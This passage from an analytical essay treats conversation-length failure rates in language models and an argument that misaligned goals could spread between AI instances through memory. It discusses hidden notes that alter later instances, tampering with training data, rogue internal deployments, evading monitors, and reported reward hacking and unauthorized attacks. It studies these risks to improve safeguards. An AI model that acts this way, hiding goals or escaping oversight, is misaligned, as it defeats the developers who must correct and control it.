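Early departures distort the hazard of a first bad reply less than they distort the share of bad replies, because a user who leaves after the first bad reply has already been counted. If a user leaves before any bad reply, analysts treat the conversation as censored, meaning they use the turns it had and assume nothing about the turns it might have had. This works only if the users who left faced the same risk as those who stayed, so it fails when users leave because the replies are becoming strange.

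The hazard can also appear to fall even if no conversation ends early. Suppose a tenth of conversations have a 10 percent chance of going wrong at each turn, perhaps because of their topic, and the rest have a 0.1 percent chance. Among conversations that have not yet gone wrong, the hazard is 1.1 percent at turn 1, 0.25 percent at turn 20 and 0.11 percent at turn 50. It falls because most of the risky conversations go wrong early and are no longer counted, although no conversation has become safer.

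### Studies of the time to first failure

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment, and a few researchers have applied it to language models.

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) started with questions that a model had answered correctly, then challenged each answer up to eight times, for example by appealing to an expert. They recorded when the model first gave a wrong answer and treated conversations with no wrong answer by the eighth challenge as censored. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns.

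The hazard rose sharply when a challenge differed greatly in meaning from the one before it. But the challenges followed eight fixed patterns, so a large change in meaning may partly reflect a switch to a more persuasive kind of challenge.

Li and colleagues also report that cumulative drift, the sum of all these changes so far, protected models from failure. Survivorship alone might produce this result, because cumulative drift can only grow, so conversations that last longer before the first wrong answer tend to accumulate more of it. They argue that the effect is real because a second type of statistical model gave the same result, but that model uses summaries of drift over each conversation, which could have the same problem. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed early, after a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with protection.

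Estimates of the hazard can be useful while a conversation is still running. In a test on 140 past conversations, a monitor built by Li and colleagues gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, and gave a false warning in 19 percent of those that didn't. That false warning rate seems acceptable when 88 of 140 conversations fail. If only one in 10,000 failed, the same monitor would give about 2,500 false warnings for every correct one.

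The overall hazard fell after the first step in one study of agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on children's ability to wait for a reward. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for one twice as large. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2 percent of agents took the small reward at the first step. At each later step, an average of about 0.7 percent of the remaining agents took it.

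Among individual models, the hazard stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, was highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and had a second peak later for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Some of the overall fall may come from mixing different kinds of runs. For example, agents told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking the reward at any given step as agents told to act as an adult, so many of the impatient agents would have dropped out early, leaving a more patient group.

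These results are evidence against a general rule that risk per turn rises with conversation length. They provide little evidence about serious misconduct, because taking the smaller reward harms nobody and the models were mostly small or old. Each run also ended at the first failure, so Bogdanov and colleagues could not measure whether a model would keep failing afterward.

### Designs that compare like with like

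Researchers can avoid many of the problems with raw logs by controlling what varies between conversations. They have four main ways to do this:

| Design | What the experimenter does | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | Asks the same question at set turns, in a copy of the conversation | How the answer changes with the history so far |
| Edited history | Changes earlier replies but keeps the number of turns the same | The effect of those replies on the next one |
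| Resampling | Cuts a real conversation at some point and generates the next reply again | The chance of a bad reply at that point |
| Continuation test | Starts from a trajectory that has already gone wrong | The chance that the misconduct continues |

When researchers ask the same probe questions throughout a conversation, later answers can't get worse merely because the questions get harder. ContextEcho, the study of long coding sessions, used this design. Survivorship can still affect the results because only long sessions reach turn 1,000, so researchers should compare early and late probes from the same sessions. They also can't tell from this design whether a change comes from the conversation's length or its content.

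Editing a model's history can separate those two causes, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-sum experiment. However, planted text may affect a model differently from a rare lapse of its own.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behavior by resampling replies in real ChatGPT conversations. They picked random user messages, kept each conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. Two models can continue the same conversations from the same points, so differences in users, topics or conversation length cannot explain a difference between the models.

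The earlier replies in these histories came from an older model, which could bias the forecast. To measure this bias, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on histories from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's. Using the older model's histories caused less error than the testing environment, where tools could behave differently from live ones. If the environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold. The actual forecast for "calculator hacking", a type of reward hacking, was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns instead of 35.2.

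A 2.5-fold error seems tolerable, but most real histories contain no serious misconduct, and borrowed histories might cause larger errors when the last reply was a lie or sabotage.

Tools are a bigger problem for agents, whose actions change files and other systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution: another model, with access to the original code, simulates the tools. When a judge model compared a real trajectory with a resampled one, it identified the resampled one as real 42 percent of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would do so 50 percent of the time.

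Williams and colleagues graded only one new reply per conversation and combined cut points from all lengths, so their published rates are neither hazards nor continuation rates. The same method could estimate the hazard by resampling only from conversations with no bad reply so far and sorting the results by turn number, and the continuation rate by resampling only from points just after a bad reply.

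Naturally occurring misconduct may be too rare to show how risk changes with conversation length. If misconduct begins once in 10,000 turns, a developer needs about a million turns to find 100 cases. A continuation test avoids this search by starting from a transcript in which an agent has already done something wrong. The experimenter has the model continue from there and records whether it continues the misconduct, stops or reports it. One example is the investment experiment in which other models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini.

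A continuation test can't measure how often misconduct begins. To show that the earlier misconduct causes the later misconduct, the experimenter also needs a control transcript with only the earlier misconduct removed, as in the forking test.

The choice of transcript can bias the result in either direction. Experimenters may choose transcripts with flagrant or repeated misconduct, which probably raises the continuation rate. But a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test or notices that someone else wrote the transcript.

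### How much a clean test shows

If a test of n independent turns finds no bad replies, and each turn has the same chance p of being bad, the usual 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. This bound is the largest p for which the chance of finding no bad replies, (1 − p)ⁿ, is at least 5 percent. For 1,000 turns, it is about 0.3 percent.

Turns from the same conversation are rarely independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two turns of one conversation. It is 0 if a bad turn reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if every conversation is either entirely good or entirely bad. For conversations of m turns, a standard correction divides the total number of turns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 1,000 turns come from 50 conversations of 20 turns each, and ρ is 0.3, the effective number of turns is

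1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149

The upper bound is then about 3/149, or 2 percent, which is nearly seven times as high as before. Other correlations give very different answers:

| Correlation within a conversation | Effective number of turns | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 2% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so the estimate has to come from other data. The correction is also only a rule of thumb. A fuller model, in which every conversation has its own fixed failure rate, gives a bound of about 1 percent for a correlation of 0.3.

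The correction applies to the share of bad turns but may not apply to the hazard. In the two-state chain, every turn after a good one is a separate chance for misbehavior to begin, however slowly an instance recovers. A thousand clean turns therefore still put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the onset rate. But one onset can lead to many bad turns. With an onset rate of 0.3 percent and a recovery rate of 5 percent, about 2.3 percent of the turns in 20-turn conversations would be bad.

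The bound on onset is also weaker if some conversations are much riskier than others, because a sample of 50 may include few or none of the risky ones.

A single bound for all turns can also hide a rise in risk late in the conversation. Only 50 of the 1,000 turns are twentieth turns, so the test can't rule out a hazard of nearly 6 percent at turn 20. To bound that hazard near 0.3 percent, a developer would need to see no failures at turn 20 in about 1,000 conversations that were still clean after 19 turns.

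Repeating the same starting point many times doesn't make the sample more varied. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request, which is enough to measure each rate well. But they used only two requests, so their results are weak evidence of how models respond to harmful requests in general.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, which would mean that the chance of a violation at each message rises. The example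 alone doesn't show this, because a small constant chance at each message would also produce such an answer eventually.

Two months later, OpenAI tested its models on long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable, and that the safety of the October version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

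OpenAI didn't specify whether the 95 percent refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, 64 percent of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one failure. If the figure refers to whole conversations, only 5 percent will.

Newer results show further improvement but don't give a hazard either. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually, safe responses increased by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The starting rates aren't given, so a 50 percent increase could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger emerges from the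 broader context.

These tests mainly measure whether a model connects a user's earlier warning signs with a later request, not whether it repeats its own mistakes. Keeping more state can help the model make that connection. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI's updates increased GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors that could also carry over into later conversations.

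The GPT-5.6 system card includes simulated extended conversations in which an adversarial user responds to what the model says. OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies, combining all turns:

| Topic | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 86.8% | 85.6% |

OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. The rates also don't show whether the failures were spread across many conversations or concentrated in a few.

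OpenAI could distinguish these cases without running new tests, because it has already graded every reply. For each turn number, it would need to publish how many conversations had no earlier violations, how many of those had their first violation at that turn, and how often one violation followed another.

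## The argument that rare misaligned goals could persist in deployment

Pre-release tests examine a model fresh from training, even when the test conversations are long. After release, the model may work for months with memory files, code and messages that earlier instances wrote. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, argues that a model could start with largely good motives, pass its tests honestly and still acquire dangerous goals during those months. He considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer, though quite unlikely with current models.

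An earlier post, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, gives a hypothetical example. An AI dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare, meaning the possible interests of AI systems. The most it usually does is replace some meaningless filler text with more pleasant text. But occasionally it tries to make later instances care more about AI welfare by writing a note in a memory that humans can't read. Eventually instances care enough that they secretly tamper with the training data of future models to gain power. The post describes the whole risk as "currently speculative".

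The argument has five premises:

1. Some inputs in deployment give a model a misaligned goal, an aim its developer would reject, that tests did not reveal.
2. The goal can reach state that later instances read.
3. A goal about the long term gives the instance that holds it a reason to preserve it.
4. Later instances take up the goal and act on it.
5. Oversight does not remove the goal before it does serious harm.

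### Goals that tests miss

A deployment is far larger than any test, so it will contain behavior that the test was too small to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example. The model sometimes ignored instructions to get past a technical obstacle, and in fewer than one in 500,000 of its outputs, it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. If the rate were exactly that high, a test of 100,000 outputs would have an 82 percent chance of missing the behavior, while a deployment of 100 million outputs would contain about 200 cases.

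A larger test might not help if deployment differs in kind from testing. Mallen suggests that an AI might consider an ambitious strategy only when it is clearly operating in the real world and has more computing power within reach. Tests have also missed serious problems in practice. After Mythos 5 attacked real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment that severe.

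But in these cases, models broke rules to finish a task, and none shows a model acquiring an ambitious long-term goal. In the comments under the earlier Redwood post, a critic argued that if training has not produced a power-seeking model, deployment is very unlikely to do so, because whatever made such goals hard to acquire in training would still apply afterward. A defender of the post replied that almost nothing a model does in training affects the world beyond the current exercise, so it has little reason to care about what comes later. In deployment, its work remains, and later instances may continue the same project.

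The critic accepted that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural in deployment, but doubted that it would often lead to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. There is therefore good evidence for the part of this premise about rare misconduct, but only an argument for the part about rare ambitious goals.

### From one instance to the next

Mallen says a misaligned goal could already spread through shared code or the internet, and he reads the Grok episode as an example of the latter. More speculatively, a goal could also spread through online learning or through memories stored as numbers instead of words.

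A misaligned goal could also spread if an instance started an unauthorized copy of itself on the developer's computers, which safety researchers call a rogue internal deployment. The copy could then alter the memory files, system prompts or serving software that other instances depend on, so the goal could reach even instances with no shared memory. Mallen thinks current models are beginning to show signs that they could launch such copies.

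The critic's main objection was that text may be too weak to pass on a misaligned goal. The weights stay fixed, so a memory would have to turn Claude or GPT into a schemer through words alone, and the critic doubted that even a determined search could find words that would do this to current models. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, later agents seemed to obey harmful notes more than adopt the goals behind them. This is much better evidence that agents can inherit a particular harmful action than that they can inherit a goal.

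### Why a long-term goal might preserve itself

If readers of a bad note can write notes of their own, the earlier formula for bad memory entries becomes a simple model of an epidemic, which shows what the third premise adds. Each instance with the goal produces, on average,

R = w × m × u

new ones, where w and u are again the chances of writing the note and acting on it, and m is the average number of later instances that read it. If R is below 1, each original case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting itself. If R is above 1, the goal tends to keep spreading until something stops it.

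Suppose 20 later instances read each note and each has a 10 percent chance of taking up its content. An instance that has cut a corner might record this 5 percent of the time, so each case would lead to an average of 0.1 new cases (R = 0.1), or about 1.1 cases in total, counting the original. An instance with a goal about the distant future has a reason to write it down every time, and if it does, R is 2. Such a goal could eventually become more common than the cut corner even if it arose a thousand times less often.

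The critic replied that selection would favor notes that spread quickly over those that spread slowly, so in the near term the critic expected sloppy work and cheating on scores to spread, not a desire for power. A memory system could favor slower notes only by judging notes over long periods, which would leave few rounds of selection. If a note gains 10 percent on its rivals in each round, its share relative to theirs grows about 142-fold in a year with weekly rounds, but only 21 percent with a round every six months. The critic also expected selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

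The defender answered that a schemer's goal "might stick because it tries to stick". One instance that intends to preserve its goal can make w high without any history of selection. The goal might even start out good. In the defender's example, an agent assigned to improve AI oversight notices that cheating would earn a better score. If it works honestly, online learning may replace it with a version that cheats, so it has a reason to deceive the training process to continue its research.

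This reply seems right about motive, but a motive to write a note doesn't make the note persuasive. In the formula, the motive raises w and leaves u unchanged.

### Planning and concealment

To do serious harm, later instances would have to recognize an opportunity and act without exposing the goal first. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 are the best evidence that instances can sustain a shared plan over days.

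Staying hidden for months is much harder, and Mallen agrees that current models plan, conceal and execute too unreliably for the scenario to be likely. Anthropic relied on the same point in April, when it judged that bypassing its monitoring was "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence" that Mythos Preview usually showed. The most important claim in its August 2026 risk report is that models are poor at concealment, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post about the report.

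This is probably the best current objection to the argument, but it depends on a limitation that Mallen expects to disappear soon. The evidence for it also comes largely from evaluations, and Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model good at concealment might recognize an evaluation and hide that ability too. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

### Text that people can read and delete

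Reading a memory file is far easier for a developer than finding a goal in billions of weights. According to the earlier Redwood Research post, a developer can also almost always reset the AI to its initial state. Other options are to delete memories periodically, divide them into several independent stores, or have a copy of the model without access to the memories monitor the other copies. A harmful note can't change the goals of a monitor that never reads it as its own memory, although such a monitor may lack the context to recognize a bad action.

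Imperfect deletion can still stop the spread. In the epidemic example, if each note were deleted after 8 readings instead of 20, R would fall from 2 to 0.8, and each original case would lead to five cases in total instead of spreading indefinitely.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate at present. It also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on spread through subliminal associations, in which text carries a disposition without stating it. Filters and monitors would have much more trouble catching this kind of spread.

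Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to reveal itself by acting more than once. Suppose a model has n good opportunities for sabotage and takes each with the same independent probability. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when that probability is 1/n, and even then it is only about 37 percent for large n. In the remaining cases, the model either never acts or acts at least twice, which gives monitors another chance to catch it. In response to a related argument, Mallen objects that attempts may not be spread evenly over time. An AI without a good opportunity to spread its goal might not try, so its attempts could cluster where they are most likely to succeed.

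The best support for the fifth premise is that developers have been slow to notice much cruder failures. Zvi points to evaluations in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. These were evaluations, not monitored everyday use, but a harmful memory could cause a lot of harm in the time such a review takes.

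### Recklessness without a wish to survive

The argument covers cases where an instance preserves a goal on purpose. It also covers cases where reckless conduct stays in the context or memory and later outputs continue it, even though no instance wants power or survival. Mallen allows for both, and suggests that AIs might continue misconduct they see in their context without any strategic plan.

| Premise | Deliberate version | Undeliberate version |
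|---|---|---|
| Tests miss it | A rare long-term goal | A rare reckless act |
| It reaches lasting state | An instance records the goal to preserve it | Ordinary notes, code or history are enough |
| The goal favors its own preservation | Needed | Not needed |
| Later instances act on it | They adopt the goal, plan and conceal | They copy the act or build on it |
| Oversight fails | Against agents that may resist it | Only by being too slow |

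The non-deliberate version does not need the third premise and relies much less on the first and fourth, so it is considerably more likely. It is also easier to stop, because no instance has a reason to restore a deleted note, and good examples or a sensible check can end the pattern by accident. Mallen expects that misconduct spreading this way through current models would be relatively minor or easy to notice.

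The harm before a reset depends mostly on how fast the agent works and what it has permission to do. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions a day, every session reads a bad note, and 2 percent act on it. If the operator finds the note after five days, the agent will have taken 100 bad actions. Engineers could restore 100 disabled tests, but if one action deleted the only backup or published customers' data, clearing the agent's memory would not undo it.

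A reckless model could cause damage that looks planned. Anthropic considered it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would work around a security rule in a way that left a permanent vulnerability, or set up a rogue deployment just to avoid a limit on its permissions. Such a deployment could continue outside the developer's monitoring even if no instance had survival as a goal.

The two versions also overlap. Some agents in the July incidents deliberately passed plans to other agents, apparently to complete their assignments. An agent can deliberately preserve a plan just to finish a task, without seeking power.

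A risk report might overlook the unintentional version because of how it defines misalignment. Anthropic's April report covers harmful side effects of misaligned actions but excludes "honest mistakes". Suppose one instance recklessly records a stranger's server as a permitted target, and a later instance attacks it in good faith. The report covers the first instance's conduct, but the attack would seem to be excluded as an honest mistake.

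### Section 5.5.3 of the Mythos Preview report

In section 5.5.3 of the April report, Anthropic discusses how misalignment could spread between instances, or between parts of one long session through compaction. It considers two kinds of information that could pass along these routes: an unusual piece of text that triggers misalignment, and a complex plan for several instances to carry out.

Anthropic argues that a rare misaligned goal would have to spread through code, internal messages or other text that automated monitors or employees see. Mythos Preview did not seem to reason in code during training, and recent models struggle to invent ciphers that monitors can't read. If a large piece of text carrying such a goal reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably come across it. A first attempt to spread one would also likely fail or cause misalignment that was easy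 to detect.

The section offers this reassurance only for attacks that take days and for damage that people can repair. It acknowledges that agents could communicate on the open internet with less monitoring, but rates the risk as low, partly because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. That reason would not apply to a model on general release.

The argument from numbers works well for complex plans. If 300 instances receive a plan and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. The argument is much weaker for a short note that looks harmless. Employees could read "Skip the billing tests; they are out of date" 300 times without becoming suspicious, because whatever made the first reader accept it would also affect the others. Section 5.5.3 is therefore a better answer to the deliberate version than to the unintentional one.

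Mallen largely agrees with the section's conclusion about Mythos Preview, but objects that it seems ad hoc because the report's later assessments of alignment and overall risk never refer to it. Those assessments focus on which dispositions the model has, and rest on the implicit assumption that its motives at the start of deployment will last. He proposes adding the spread of misalignment between instances as a separate risk pathway, and discussing how stable the model's motives are over the deployment.

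He also doubts that Anthropic could simply point to earlier deployments in which nothing spread, because each new model is more capable and he expects greater capability to make spread possible.

At the time, Mallen found no comparable discussion from other developers. He reports that the documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model, although OpenAI's gave more relevant evidence than the other two. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk overall but didn't mention spread during deployment. Anthropic had covered the topic before April, in sections with the same title in its February 2026 *Risk Report* and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

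### Motives over time in the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It lists eight risk pathways, up from six, but the new ones concern sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, and spread between instances is still not a separate pathway.

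*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes the report as claiming that misalignment is highly unlikely to arise after release unless the same kind of behavior has shown up in training. If that is right, the argument fails at its first premise. Anthropic's audits gave no warning about Mythos 5, which weakens the claim somewhat, although an audit can also miss behavior that did occur in training.

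The report estimates the risk from each type of misalignment as a product:

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. According to Zvi and the forum post, Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely because it would probably have noticed such a problem. Anthropic is less sure that context-dependent misalignment is absent, but expects to catch it before it causes a catastrophe.

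A misaligned goal that spread through memory would be context-dependent during testing, when tests could miss it, and pervasive some months later. Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. The goal could therefore escape detection while it was rare, and safeguards might not prevent the harm once it had spread. Estimating the risks of context-dependent and pervasive misalignment separately could understate the risk from a goal that spreads.

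Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. It doesn't report finding that a model's motives changed during deployment.

A developer could look for such a change by running the same audit on a fresh copy of the model and on copies with the memory and files from months of real work. According to the earlier Redwood post, an artificial memory might not be a good substitute, because a developer may be unable to simulate the long chain of events that determines which notes survive. Audits during deployment would avoid this problem but would need staff who may already be testing the next model.
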